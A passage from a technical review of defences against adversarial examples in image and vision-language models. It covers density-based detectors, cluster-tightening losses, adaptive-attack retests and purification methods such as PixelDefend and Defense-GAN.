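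LID(x) = −[ (1/k) Σ ln(rᵢ / r_k) ]⁻¹.

For neighbours at distances 1, 2 and 4, the logarithms are −1.39, −0.69 and 0. Their average is −0.69, which gives an estimate of about 1.4. For neighbours at 3.2, 3.6 and 4, the average is −0.11, which gives an estimate of about 9.1. The furthest neighbour is at distance 4 in both cases, but in the second case all the neighbours are at similar distances, as they tend to be in a space of many dimensions.

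LID is not a density, since doubling every distance lowers the density but leaves the LID unchanged. Ma and colleagues proposed it because density measures can miss differences in local structure. In their illustration, a normal point and an adversarial one have the same kernel density and average distance to their neighbours, but their LIDs are 1.53 and 4.36. They expect adversarial inputs to have a high LID because these inputs lie just off the data manifold, where their neighbours come from several surfaces that together span more dimensions than any one surface does.

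The detector of Ma and colleagues computes one estimate at every layer, 26 in total for their CIFAR-10 network. Each estimate uses the image's k nearest neighbours in a random batch of 100 natural training images, with k set to 20 or 30. A logistic regression trained on natural, randomly noisy and adversarial images then combines the estimates. A batch of 100 CIFAR-10 images contains only about ten of each class, so even a natural image will usually have neighbours from other classes among its nearest 20. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the estimate is unstable with so few images, and batches of 1,000 improved detection.

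### Nearest-neighbour distance

The simplest score is the distance r_k from the input to the k-th nearest of n training points. A ball of that radius around the input holds roughly k/n of the probability mass, and dividing this fraction by the ball's volume estimates the density. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (2022) first scales every feature vector to length 1, then accepts an input if r_k is below a threshold. This method requires no assumptions about the shape of the classes, but the defender has to store the training features and have enough of them near any genuine input.

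*Detecting Adversarial Samples Using Influence Functions and Nearest Neighbors* (2019) uses nearest neighbours to detect adversarial examples. It also describes an earlier method by Papernot and McDaniel that uses the neighbours' labels instead of their distances. At each layer, this method counts how many of the nearest training points have a different label from the candidate label. If an image of a seven is altered so that the network classifies it as a one, its neighbours in the early layers might still be sevens, and the mismatch would expose the alteration.

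### Are latent features Gaussian?

In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein (2025) tested the Gaussian assumption on models trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Their main example, SwinV2-B, has 1,024 features. In that many dimensions, Gaussian feature vectors from one class would have nearly the same length, because random variations in so many directions average out. The lengths of the real feature vectors varied much more than those of samples drawn from the fitted Gaussians, both within a class and between classes. Extreme values were also far too common for a Gaussian. Some classes were much more spread out than others, so the shared covariance also fitted badly.

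The detector can miss unfamiliar images that have short feature vectors. On SwinV2-B, short vectors scored as familiar and long ones as unfamiliar, whatever the image showed. An all-black picture activates little in the network, so its feature vector is short and the detector can classify it as a natural photograph.

Their remedy is to divide each feature vector by its length before fitting the means and the covariance. They tested this on 44 models with out-of-distribution images, which come from outside the classes the model was trained on. At the threshold that accepts 95% of natural images, the share of out-of-distribution images that also passed fell from 42.5% to 34.9% on average, and from 41.6% to 26.7% for SwinV2-B. Normalisation also reduced the number of kinds of artificial noise that SwinV2-B failed to detect from 10 of 17 to none. It didn't help three of the models, two of which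 already had well-behaved feature lengths.

The later *MahaVar* (Kim and Yoon, 2026) keeps the normalisation and also includes in its score the variance of an image's distances to the class means. Kim and Yoon noticed that a natural image is usually close to one class mean and far from the others, while an out-of-distribution image is fairly far from all of them. Adding the variance improved detection on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. It may help less against attacks, because an adversarial input that reaches the middle of the wrong class is also close to one mean and far from the rest. *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection* (2025) cautions that strong separation in latent space does not always improve detection.

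None of these tests use images designed to fool a detector. In *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection*, Fort (2022) cut the AUC of a strong Mahalanobis detector from 98% to 41% by changing each pixel by at most 1/255.

### What the AUC hides

An AUC summarizes a detector's performance across all thresholds, but a detector in use has only one. Its usefulness depends on how many attacks it catches at that threshold and on its false-positive rate, the share of natural inputs it flags by mistake. When attacks are rare, the false-positive rate largely determines whether the detector is usable.

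Suppose that 1,000 of a million inputs are adversarial, and that a detector catches 95% of them while wrongly flagging 5% of the natural inputs. It raises 950 correct alarms and 49,950 false ones, so fewer than 2% of its alarms are correct. If the scores of natural and adversarial inputs follow bell curves of equal width, this detector has an AUC of 99%. Reducing the false-positive rate to 0.1% while catching the same share of attacks would leave 999 false alarms, so about half of all alarms would be correct, but the AUC would rise only to 99.96%.

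The 5% of attacks that get through also matter more than they seem to, because an attacker can try again. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, an attacker who made 14 attempts would have a better than even chance of succeeding at least once.

### Detection results from 2017 and 2018

These scores became popular through results on small image classifiers, tested against a few attacks that were almost all oblivious to the detector. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes one step that changes every pixel by ε in the direction that raises the loss. The basic iterative method (BIM) takes many smaller steps. JSMA changes a few pixels by a large amount, DeepFool looks for a small change that crosses the decision boundary, and the Carlini–Wagner (C&W) attack searches for the smallest change that causes a misclassification.

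Feinman and colleagues reported AUCs of 92.6% on MNIST, 85.5% on CIFAR-10 and 90.2% on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs. Their detector combined density with uncertainty and was trained on samples of the same attacks it was tested on. Its lowest AUC was 72.2%, against FGSM on CIFAR-10.

Ma and colleagues compared LID with kernel density on five attacks and the same three datasets, and LID did better every time. On CIFAR-10, LID's AUC ranged from 82.4% against FGSM to 99.8% against a long run of BIM, while kernel density's ranged from 64.9% to 98.7%. But Lu, Chen and Yu (2018), in *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, found LID ineffective when the attacker made the adversarial examples on a different network, and limited when the attack aimed at different levels of confidence.

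Lee and colleagues then tested all three approaches on larger networks. The table gives AUCs for CIFAR-10 on a 34-layer network. Their version of the kernel detector replaces Feinman and colleagues' uncertainty measure with the network's confidence in its prediction.

| Score | Attack used to train the detector | BIM | DeepFool | C&W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel density and confidence | same as in the test | 82.3% | 81.1% | 55.9% |
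| Kernel density and confidence | FGSM only | 16.2% | 76.8% | 56.3% |
| LID | same as in the test | 96.3% | 88.5% | 82.2% |
| LID | FGSM only | 95.4% | 71.9% | 77.5% |
| Mahalanobis | same as in the test | 99.6% | 91.6% | 95.8% |
| Mahalanobis | FGSM only | 98.9% | 78.1% | 93.9% |

The Mahalanobis detector did best throughout, but its AUC against DeepFool dropped by more than 13 points when it was trained only on FGSM. The kernel detector's AUC of 16.2% against BIM is far below the 50% expected from guessing, so it usually scored adversarial images as more natural than natural ones. Ma and colleagues saw a similar reversal with an uncertainty measure, and suggested that many iterations of BIM push an image so far past the decision boundary that the network gives its wrong answer with unusually high confidence.

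The kernel score's 55.9% against C&W fits Carlini and Wagner's finding that their attack usually raised the density of CIFAR-10 features. Feinman and colleagues had found that the attack lowered the density in 92% of cases, but they used a version that changes few pixels, on a shallower, less accurate network. Lee and colleagues' near-chance result on a deeper network suggests that kernel density's early success depended on the network and the version of the attack.

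### GeoDetect and vision-language models

*GeoDetect* (Hasanebrahimi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applies the four scores to vision-language models, which learn to place a picture and its caption at nearby points in latent space. CLIP encodes images and text separately. ALBEF and TCL add an encoder that fuses the two.

Their case for using density scores begins with anisotropy, which means that the features spread much further in some directions than in others. By three different measures, the features of the vision-language models were more anisotropic than those of an ordinary ImageNet classifier. The argument then assumes that clean features lie close to a manifold, and that clean and adversarial features both follow Gaussian distributions. It models the attacker as moving a clean feature vector z as far as possible from the clean distribution, subject to a constraint. The solution is

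z′ = λ(Σ + λI)⁻¹ z,

where Σ is the covariance of the clean features and λ > 0 comes from the constraint. In a direction with variance v, this multiplies the feature by λ/(v + λ). For λ = 1, a direction with variance 4 shrinks to 20% of its original size, and one with variance 0.04 only to 96%. The altered vector has therefore lost most of what varies widely in clean data, and what remains lies mainly in the thin directions. Hasanebrahimi and colleagues conclude that it has left the manifold, and that its average distance to randomly chosen clean features is larger than before.

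The argument doesn't establish that the attack increases the average distance to clean features. The attack shrinks every component of z, which moves the features towards the origin. If the clean features were centred there, the altered vector would end up closer to them on average. The formula can increase the average distance only if the clean features are centred elsewhere, which is plausible for CLIP, whose features occupy a narrow cone. Leaving the manifold doesn't guarantee a larger average distance either. If clean features are spread evenly along a line from −10 to 10, a clean point at one end is on average 10 away from the others, but a point 1 above the middle of the line is only about 5.2 away.

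The measurements provide better support. On CLIP, adversarial features had more of their energy in directions that clean data rarely use. The ten leading directions of the clean data also reconstructed the adversarial features less accurately than clean ones.

The detectors compare an input with a random batch of clean features, 128 for CLIP and 64 for the other models. Kernel density, Mahalanobis distance and the average distance to the ten nearest neighbours use the output of the image encoder. LID uses several layers, and on CLIP it counts 100 of the 128 features as neighbours, so its estimate is not very local. Hasanebrahimi and colleagues used 80% of a mixture of clean and adversarial examples to set the thresholds and train the LID detector, and tested on the rest. The image attacks had an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 and ten steps, and some also changed one word of the text. The attacks targeted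 the features themselves, and their objective did not specifically reward making an image resemble a familiar one.

All four scores reached an AUC of 100% on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 against attacks on the image features of CLIP's convolutional encoder. On ImageNet, their AUCs ranged from 96.6% to 99.7%. LID had an AUC of 99.3% on ImageNet and flagged 1.87% of clean images at the threshold that caught 95% of attacks. At that threshold, if one image in 1,000 were adversarial, about one in twenty flagged images would be adversarial.

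Attacks on the fused features of ALBEF were much harder to detect. On ImageNet, the AUC was 81.4% for Mahalanobis distance, 78.8% for LID, 66.8% for kernel density and 51.9% for nearest neighbours. Even the Mahalanobis detector flagged 65% of clean images at the threshold that caught 95% of the attacks. In matching images with captions, nearest neighbours scored 33% against this kind of attack on TCL.

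Hasanebrahimi and colleagues also ran an adaptive attack, which disturbs the features while keeping the LID or the neighbour distance low. The attacker knows the score but has to work with a different batch of clean features from the detector's. These are the AUCs for attacks on image features in Flickr30k, a set of captioned photographs:

| Model | Neighbours, ordinary attack | Neighbours, adaptive attack | LID, ordinary attack | LID, adaptive attack |
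|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP (convolutional) | 99.99% | 67.8% | 98.5% | 83.8% |
| CLIP (transformer) | 100% | 61.2% | 99.4% | 31.6% |
| ALBEF | 99.8% | 51.4% | 95.0% | 71.8% |
| TCL | 96.1% | 51.3% | 90.9% | 77.2% |

The results of this test don't support Hasanebrahimi and colleagues' description of GeoDetect as robust. On ALBEF and TCL, the neighbour score was barely better than guessing. On the transformer version of CLIP, LID ranked most adversarial images as more familiar than clean ones. LID did better on COCO, another set of captioned photographs, with AUCs between 84% and 95%.

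The adaptive attack was probably weaker than it could have been, because it gave the detection score a fixed weight of 0.1, whereas a determined attacker would try many weights. LID detected the adaptive attack better than the ordinary one when applied to ALBEF's fused features on Flickr30k, with an AUC of 89.8% compared with 74.3%. The detector's batch size and number of neighbours also changed between the two tests, which may explain part of the rise. The higher AUC is not evidence of extra protection, because an attacker who knows the detector can still choose the ordinary attack.

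## Can training leave fewer sparse regions in latent space?

A detector works with a network's existing features. A defender can instead train the network to map natural inputs to dense parts of latent space and, ideally, to keep perturbed inputs there too. Several methods do this by changing softmax cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers. Normally, the network computes a score for each class from the features, softmax turns the scores into probabilities, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the correct class's probability.

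### Why ordinary training might spread features thinly

Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Rethinking Softmax Cross-Entropy Loss for Adversarial Robustness*, argue that softmax cross-entropy does not encourage features to cluster. Softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between class scores. With two classes, if the correct class's score is higher by m, the loss is ln(1 + e⁻ᵐ), which is 0.0067 when m is 5 and 0.000045 when m is 10. The loss therefore keeps falling as features move further from the decision boundary, but it does not change as they move parallel to it.

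To make the argument precise, they define the sample density near a point z as

SD(z) = ΔN / Vol(ΔB),

where ΔB is a small neighbourhood of z and ΔN is the number of training features inside it. For the neighbourhood, their proofs use a thin shell containing every point whose loss lies between C and C + ΔC, and they treat the density as roughly constant within a shell. They then consider softmax losses that give each class its own width. When the right class is wider than its closest rival, the shells are spheres, and the squared radius grows in proportion to |log C| as the loss C approaches zero. The training points have an ever larger surface to cover, so the sample density falls towards zero.

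That theorem doesn't apply to ordinary softmax cross-entropy, where all the widths are equal and the shells are flat slabs. For this case, Pang and colleagues conclude only that the loss doesn't explicitly control sample density, which is a weaker claim than their abstract's, that the loss encourages features to spread out sparsely.

Earlier work by Schmidt and co-authors showed that robust training can require far more examples than ordinary training. The argument for high density is that packing the existing features more tightly might supply enough examples locally. But sample density depends on the units of the latent space. In a 64-dimensional space, shrinking every feature vector and class centre tenfold raises the density by a factor of 10⁶⁴ without changing any prediction. Density can therefore matter only relative to the distance between classes and the distance an attacker can move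 the features.

### Fixed centres and a squared distance

The remedy that Pang and colleagues propose is the Max-Mahalanobis centre loss, which works as follows.

1. Before training, choose one centre μ for each class, all at the same distance from the origin and with the smallest angle between any two as large as possible. Two centres sit at opposite ends of a line, three form an equilateral triangle, and four form a regular tetrahedron.
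2. Pass a training image x with label y through the network to get its features φ(x).
3. Adjust the network to reduce ½‖φ(x) − μ_y‖², half the squared distance to the right centre. The centres themselves never move.
4. At test time, assign each image to the class with the nearest centre.

For L classes with centres of norm r, the inner product of any two centres is −r²/(L − 1), so the squared distance between them is 2r²L/(L − 1). With ten classes and a norm of 10, the squared distance is 200 × 10/9 = 222.2, and the centres are about 14.9 apart. The boundary between two classes lies halfway, about 7.45 from each centre.

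Fixing the centres avoids a problem with the older centre loss, which learns its centres during training. Used alone, the centre loss lets all features and centres shrink to zero, so it has to be combined with softmax cross-entropy. With fixed centres, every feature whose loss is below C lies within √(2C) of the centre for its class. In 64 dimensions, halving C shrinks the volume of the ball of that radius by a factor of 2³², or about four billion.

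Pang and colleagues tested a 32-layer network on CIFAR-10 with projected gradient descent (PGD), the repeated-step attack that Mądry and colleagues used for adversarial training. With 50 steps and an ℓ∞ perturbation limit of 8/255, robust accuracy was 3.6% for ordinary training and 24.8% for the new loss, with almost no drop in clean accuracy. Placing the centres at random on the same sphere gave 18.4%, so the even spacing accounted for only part of the gain. On CIFAR-100, robust accuracy rose from 7.4% to 21.9%.

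Combining the loss with adversarial training gave 55.0% on CIFAR-10, compared with 53.9% for adversarial training with softmax cross-entropy. The gap was wider, 53.5% compared with 47.8%, when the training attacks targeted particular wrong classes. So even in the original tests, the loss helped much less with adversarial training than without it.

### Pushing classes apart at several depths

*Adversarial Defense by Restricting the Hidden Space of Deep Neural Networks* (Mustafa, Khan and colleagues, 2019) attributes adversarial examples to the closeness of different classes in latent space. Its loss pulls each feature vector towards a prototype for its class, pushes it away from the other prototypes, and moves the prototypes apart. The prototypes are learned, unlike the Max-Mahalanobis centres. The same loss is added to several intermediate layers and works best deep in the network. Applied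 after the first layer alone, it left robust accuracy at 0.01%.

Their main CIFAR-10 tests used a 110-layer network and ten steps of PGD with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.03, slightly below 8/255. Robust accuracy was 0.01% with ordinary training, 27.2% with the separation loss and 46.7% with adversarial training added. On CIFAR-100, the figures were 0.17%, 25.9% and 36.1%. An attack that also targeted the prototypes made little difference.

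In their experiments, adversarial training increased clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 90.5% to 91.9%, which should have raised suspicion because adversarial training usually lowers it. A possible explanation is that the attacks used in training were too weak for the network to learn much about hard perturbations.

### Training points and perturbed points

Mustafa and colleagues state a sufficient condition for robustness that is sound in principle. If the gap between classes is more than twice the furthest distance that a perturbation within the attacker's budget can move an image's features, the sets of features reachable from images of different classes cannot overlap, and a suitably placed boundary will separate them.

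The separation loss and the centre loss both change the gap. The central objection to defending a network through compact clusters is that neither loss limits how far a perturbation can move the features, because both are computed on φ(x) for training images x, and the attacker supplies a different image x′.

The gap between the Max-Mahalanobis centres gives little protection by itself. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so changing each by 8/255 moves the image a Euclidean distance of 8/255 × √3,072, or about 1.74. If an image's features sit exactly on the right centre, the attacker has to move them at least 7.45 to reach the boundary. The attacker can do this if the network stretches distances by a factor of 4.3 in the chosen direction. Moving the centres out to a norm of 100 would put the boundary 74.5 away, but the network would then have to stretch its inputs about ten times as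 much to reach the centres.

As a photograph of a dog fades gradually into one of a cat, the features must move a distance of at least 14.9 if both images map to the centres of their clusters. Training fixes the features at the two ends but not where the jump between them occurs. The jump could follow a barely visible change to the dog photograph, and the features may then lie in the dense middle of the cat cluster, where a density detector would accept them.

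One way to address the objection is to include perturbed images in the loss. *Adversarial Neural Pruning with Latent Vulnerability Suppression* (Madaan, Shin and Hwang, 2020) defines a feature's vulnerability as the average distance between its values on a clean image and on an adversarial copy. The method penalises this distance during adversarial training and removes the most vulnerable features. The Max-Mahalanobis loss has a similar effect when combined with adversarial training, because it pulls an image and its adversarial copy towards the same centre and therefore towards each other. In both cases, the constraint on perturbed inputs comes from running attacks during training.

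### The retests

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues circumvented thirteen published defences, including the Max-Mahalanobis centre loss, in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020). They noticed that the centre-loss network had abnormal class scores, with the largest near 0 and the others near −200, as expected if each score is minus the squared distance to a centre. Softmax turns a difference of 200 into a probability of about 10⁻⁸⁷, which is too small for the 32-bit numbers that networks normally use. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss then rounds to zero, and an attack that follows it gets stuck.

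Dividing the scores by a large constant reduced robust accuracy from 24% to 18%. Tramèr and colleagues then replaced cross-entropy with ‖φ(x′) − μ_i‖², the squared distance from the altered image's features to the centre of class i, and minimised it for each wrong class in turn. This reduced the network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to less than 0.5% at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.031.

Pang and colleagues attacked the distances to the centres directly, and reported 26.6% robust accuracy against a targeted version with the same objective. Tramèr and colleagues are therefore not quite fair to the paper as it now stands when they describe the original evaluation as lacking adaptive attacks. The important difference seems to be that Pang and colleagues aimed at one wrong class per image, whereas Tramèr and colleagues tried them all, and an untargeted attacker needs only one to work.

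A broader retest gave the same result. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) introduced AutoAttack, which combines four attacks and needs no tuning for each model. Two are improved forms of PGD, one looks for the smallest change that causes an error, and one searches at random without gradients. A model gets credit for an image only if all four attacks fail. The table shows results for CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, except for TRADES, a variant of adversarial training, which was tested at 0.031.

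| Training method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy originally reported | Robust accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max-Mahalanobis centre loss | 93.5% | 31.4% | 0.0% |
| Centre loss with adversarial training | 80.9% | 55.0% | 43.5% |
| Class separation (Mustafa and colleagues) | 89.2% | 32.3% | 0.3% |
| Adversarial training (Mądry and colleagues) | 87.1% | 47.0% | 44.0% |
| TRADES | 84.9% | 56.4% | 53.1% |

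The network trained with the centre loss alone kept 89.5% accuracy under PGD with cross-entropy, but its accuracy fell to zero under PGD with a loss that does not change when all the scores are rescaled. Nearly all the apparent robustness came from the cross-entropy attack failing to find a useful gradient.

The model that combined the centre loss with adversarial training kept 43.5%, within half a point of the model that Mądry and colleagues trained with adversarial training alone. The networks may differ in architecture, so this difference means little, but the comparison gives no evidence that compact clusters added robustness. Tramèr and colleagues similarly found that many other defences that combined a new idea with adversarial training were less robust than adversarial training alone.

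Before publishing, Tramèr and colleagues contacted the developers of all thirteen defences. One unnamed team did not respond, and the rest acknowledged that the attacks worked. Tramèr and colleagues do not call the underlying techniques worthless, since a better version of one might survive a strong evaluation.

### Reverse cross-entropy and a detector

Compact clusters might still help a detector, even if they don't help the classifier. The research group behind the Max-Mahalanobis centres had earlier designed a loss for this purpose, called reverse cross-entropy. In *Towards Robust Detection of Adversarial Examples*, Pang, Du and colleagues (2017) trained networks with this loss and paired them with the kernel density score.

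Reverse cross-entropy trains a network to give the right class the lowest probability. For ten classes, the target probabilities are 0 for the right class and 1/9 for each of the others. After training, the researchers flip the sign of every score, so the right class scores highest and the nine wrong classes stay roughly tied. The method confines the features of each class to a thin region where the wrong classes have nearly equal scores.

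Suppose an attacker wants a network to mistake a cat for a dog. The shortest route raises the dog score above those of the other wrong classes, which moves the features out of the thin region and into a part of latent space where the detector had few training points. If the attacker stays within the region, the features reach the boundary where all ten classes tie and the network's confidence is only 10%. The detector should therefore force the attacker to make larger changes.

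Reverse cross-entropy training mostly improved detection on CIFAR-10 when attacks ignored the detector. For a high-confidence version of the C&W attack, the kernel density detector's AUC rose from 75.4% with ordinary training to 91.8%. For the standard C&W attack, it rose from 95.3% to 98.2%, but for FGSM it fell slightly. Even with ordinary training, the detector did far better here than the similar one that Lee and colleagues tested on another network.

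Pang and colleagues also ran an attack that penalised any density below the median for training images. They measured the size of its changes to images as the root-mean-square change per pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 255. The average change needed rose from 1.26 to 3.89 on CIFAR-10 and from 17.1 to 31.6 on MNIST. They argue that the changes had become visible noise, so the resulting images were no longer strictly adversarial examples.

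This is plausible for MNIST but doubtful for CIFAR-10. An ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 allows a root-mean-square change of up to 8, about twice the average the attack needed, although this attack could concentrate its changes on a few pixels. The detector also gave little protection once the attacker accounted for it. On CIFAR-10, 88% of the attack's images had a density at least as high as the median training image. The attacker could evidently move the features out of one thin region and into another. The experiments measure distortion for this attack rather than robust accuracy at a fixed budget and don't combine the loss with adversarial training, so the results are hard to compare with those for the centre loss.

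### Training in the gaps between classes

Instead of tightening the clusters directly, a defender can create training points in the empty space between them. Verma, Lamb and colleagues (2018), in *Manifold Mixup*, observed that ordinary networks give confident predictions almost everywhere in latent space, including places that no training image reaches. Their method picks a layer at random, runs two images up to that layer and blends their hidden states:

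h̃ = λh + (1 − λ)h′,

where λ is a random number between 0 and 1. It blends the labels in the same proportions, then continues through the rest of the network and trains on the result. Blending 70% of a seven with 30% of a one, for example, gives a hidden state that the network should call 70% seven and 30% one.

As a side effect, blending flattens each class's cluster in the directions that point towards other classes, because the network can't match both labels if different pairs of images produce the same blended state with different labels. Verma and colleagues measured the spread of each class of MNIST digits in all but its widest direction. It was 78.7 with ordinary training, 41.0 with blending, and at least 66.9 with three other common regularisers.

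"Manifold Mixup" argues that flattening each class's hidden states makes them occupy a much smaller volume, so a hidden state drawn at random from the space the data span is more likely to get a low-confidence prediction. This is reasonable for random points, but an attacker doesn't choose points at random. The theorem about flattening is also weaker than it may sound. Under ideal conditions, each class's hidden states lie in a subspace with (number of hidden units − number of classes + 1) dimensions. With ten classes, that is three dimensions if there are 12 units, but 503 if there are 512.

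The attack results fit this reading. On CIFAR-10, Manifold Mixup raised accuracy against the single-step FGSM attack from 36.3% to 77.5%, compared with 56.1% for an adversarially trained network. (Verma and colleagues do not state the perturbation budget for this comparison.) They found no significant improvement against multi-step attacks such as PGD. They had expected this, because blending explores only the directions from one training example to another, and an attacker can use any direction. Manifold Mixup is still worth using to improve ordinary accuracy, since it cut the test error of an 18-layer network from 4.8% to 3.0%.

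### Neural collapse

In 2020, Papyan and co-authors described neural collapse, which called into question the premise that ordinary training leaves features scattered. Late in training with the usual cross-entropy loss, the features of each class move towards their class mean, and the class means settle into the same equally spaced arrangement as the Max-Mahalanobis centres. The two accounts are compatible if collapse means that classes are compact relative to the distance between them, because sample density also depends on the overall scale of the features. But classification should depend on relative compactness, which ordinary networks can achieve while remaining easy to fool.

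*On the Robustness of Neural Collapse and the Neural Collapse of Robustness* (2023) found that small adversarial perturbations disrupt this structure in ordinarily trained networks, so compact features are not sufficient for robustness. They are not necessary either. Adversarial training produces strong collapse on both clean and perturbed images and TRADES produces none, but the TRADES model was more robust in the AutoAttack tests than the model of Mądry and colleagues.

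The same experiments suggest that the last layer may be the wrong place to intervene. Simple nearest-neighbour classifiers built on the networks' features could be very robust. Results across layers indicated that even ordinary networks keep some robustness in their early layers but lose it quickly in later ones. Tightening the final clusters does not by itself stop the earlier layers from amplifying a perturbation.

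Researchers have continued to design defences around the geometry of the classes. *3D-ANC* (2025) encourages equal angles between class centres in networks that recognise objects from 3D point clouds, in the hope that better-separated features will resist attacks. *CCAR* (2026) criticises this equal spacing for spreading information across all dimensions. It instead confines the information to separate blocks of dimensions, and argues that the nearly silent regions between them will absorb adversarial perturbations. This argument holds only if those regions also stay silent on inputs chosen by an attacker, and their silence on natural data doesn't guarantee that.

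*CÆNL* (2026), which also trains with a loss based on neural collapse, concludes more cautiously that compact features on clean data don't imply robustness, which has to be tested separately. In AutoAttack tests on CIFAR-10, almost none of the gain from the centre loss or from class separation remained without adversarial training. The newer designs use a different geometry or a different kind of data, but the centre loss also had a geometric argument behind it, and its robust accuracy fell from 31.4% to zero.

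## Can an unfamiliar input or hidden state be moved back?

Purification moves the attacker's image or its hidden features towards values that were common in training, whereas a loss that tightens clusters is applied only to training images.

### A denoiser inside the network

Lamb, Binas and colleagues (2018), in *Fortified Networks*, placed denoising autoencoders between the layers of an image classifier. A denoising autoencoder is a small network that learns to turn a noisy version of a vector back into the clean one. For a hidden state h, it works as follows:

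1. Add random Gaussian noise n to h.
2. Encode and decode the result to get r(h + n), an estimate of h.
3. Send r(h + n) to the next layer in place of h.

Training penalises the squared error ‖r(h + n) − h‖² on clean images. A second penalty, ‖r(h′ + n) − h‖², starts from the hidden state h′ of an adversarial copy of the image but keeps the clean state h as the target. The network minimises both penalties along with the usual classification loss on clean and adversarial images. Lamb and colleagues showed a benefit only when they combined the penalties with this adversarial training.

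The link to density comes from an approximation. For a well-trained denoiser and noise with a small standard deviation σ,

(r(h) − h) / σ² ≈ ∇ log p(h).

The right-hand side points in the direction in which the density p rises fastest, so a trained denoiser can give this direction without an estimate of the density itself. Suppose clean values follow a bell curve centred on 0 with standard deviation 1, and σ is 0.1. The best guess at the clean value behind a noisy 2 is 2/1.01, or 1.98, because values nearer the centre are more common. The correction is −0.0198, and dividing it by σ² gives −1.98, close to the true gradient of log p, which is −2.

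The denoiser's corrections are useful only near the training data, and an attacker may be able to push a state further out. Training with larger noise makes the corrections useful further away, but it also blurs the density that the denoiser learns.

Even a perfect gradient can point to the wrong class. Suppose the values of some feature cluster around 0 for sevens and around 10 for ones, with equal spreads. If an attacker moves a seven's value to 6, the density rises towards 10, so the denoiser pushes the seven further into the ones. The second penalty can counter this, because its target is the seven's original state.

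An MNIST experiment suggests that the second penalty accounted for nearly all the benefit. Against FGSM with a budget of 0.3, adversarial training alone gave 96.36% accuracy. Adding the denoiser gave 96.46% without the second penalty and 97.69% with it, so moving states towards higher density added only about 0.1 percentage points by itself. Adversarial training alone reached 99.2% with a different activation function, higher than any of the fortified networks in the comparison. Lamb and colleagues acknowledged that their baselines had probably been too weak.

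### Results on CIFAR-10

On CIFAR-10, Fortified Networks reached 81.8% accuracy against FGSM with a budget of 0.03, compared with 79.3% for adversarial training alone. An autoencoder on the input pixels gave 79.8%. FGSM takes only one step, so these figures are weak evidence of robustness to stronger attacks.

The follow-up work on State-Reification Networks used PGD with the same budget. Lamb and colleagues compared small convolutional networks that had denoisers with versions that had the same number of extra units but no reconstruction loss. With a denoiser after every convolutional layer, accuracy under 200 steps of PGD rose from 32.2% to 41.5%. A slightly different small network gained about four points under 100 steps. The gains were much smaller on two larger, stronger residual networks, where adding only a single denoiser raised accuracy from 37.9% to 39.2% and from 43.3% to 44.1%.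 The best result was still below the 46% that Mądry and colleagues had reported for adversarial training at a slightly larger budget.

Lamb and colleagues also checked whether the denoisers were only interfering with the attack. Removing the random noise during the attack lowered accuracy from 40.1% to 38.2%, so the noise had hidden some errors, but the matching baseline had only 33.4%. Ignoring the denoisers when computing gradients weakened the attack and raised accuracy to 67.1%, so using that attack alone would have greatly overestimated the defence.

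Moving hidden states back worked better against accidental errors. In one task, a recurrent network read a string one symbol at a time and had to decide whether it was symmetric. Denoising the network's hidden state cut test errors by as much as 70%. Small errors can build up as the network reads, but no attacker is choosing them to exploit the denoiser.

### Hidden layers or pixels?

Both papers argue that unfamiliar points are easier to recognise in hidden layers, where the classes are less tangled than in pixel space. Their experiments tested this using autoencoders of various sizes, trained on small MNIST networks, and FGSM attacks on those networks. The measure was the ratio of reconstruction error on adversarial images to the error on clean ones. As the autoencoder shrank, this ratio stayed roughly constant in hidden layers but fell quickly towards zero in pixel space, so only a large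 autoencoder could detect the attack there.

The result supports using a small model of the hidden states, at least on an easy dataset and against an attack that ignored the autoencoder. It doesn't support putting the denoiser as deep as possible. Lamb and colleagues point out that once a perturbation has passed through the earlier layers, the deeper hidden states may already look normal. In the extreme case, a denoiser on the final class probabilities could detect only an unnatural combination of probabilities. They therefore recommend denoisers at several depths. Their concern is real, since Carlini and Wagner found that most adversarial CIFAR-10 images looked more familiar than the originals at the last hidden layer.

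### Searching for a more likely image

PixelDefend (2018) works on pixels. It uses a PixelCNN, a network that processes an image row by row and computes the probability of each pixel value given all the earlier ones. The product of these probabilities is the likelihood of the whole image.

PixelDefend trained a PixelCNN on clean CIFAR-10 images and found that attacks changing each pixel by up to 8/255 systematically lowered the likelihood the model assigned to an image. Random noise of the same size also lowered it, but the classifier still labeled 87% of the noisy images correctly, so a low likelihood did not prove that an image had been attacked.

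To purify an image, PixelDefend goes through the pixels in order and replaces each value with the most likely one within 16 steps of the original, given the pixels it has already chosen. A value of 120, for example, can become anything from 104 to 136. This greedy search may not find the most likely image overall, but a standard gradient-based search did worse and usually lowered the likelihood. The limit of 16 is a compromise, because too small a limit leaves the attack effective, while having no limit would turn every input into the same most likely picture.

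*Defense-GAN* (Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa, 2018) instead uses a generative adversarial network, whose generator G learns to turn a short random code z into a realistic image. Given an input x, Defense-GAN searches for the code that minimises ‖G(z) − x‖², typically taking 200 gradient steps from each of ten random starting points. It then classifies G(z) in place of x. G should be able to approximate natural images closely but not adversarial noise, so replacing x with G(z) should remove the noise. With too many steps, however, G(z) started to reproduce some of the noise, and accuracy under attack began to fall as a result.

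PixelDefend reported 46% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 against perturbations of up to 8/255, compared with zero for the undefended network. Defense-GAN reported 91.6% to 98.9% accuracy on MNIST against three attacks that supposedly had full access to the defence.

Both teams cited the difficulty of computing gradients as evidence of robustness. The PixelDefend team tried to attack the complete system and found that the gradients vanished, even after ten hours of computing for 100 images. Samangouei and colleagues argued that an attacker would have to trace the gradient back through every step of the search.

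### Hidden gradients and the wrong class

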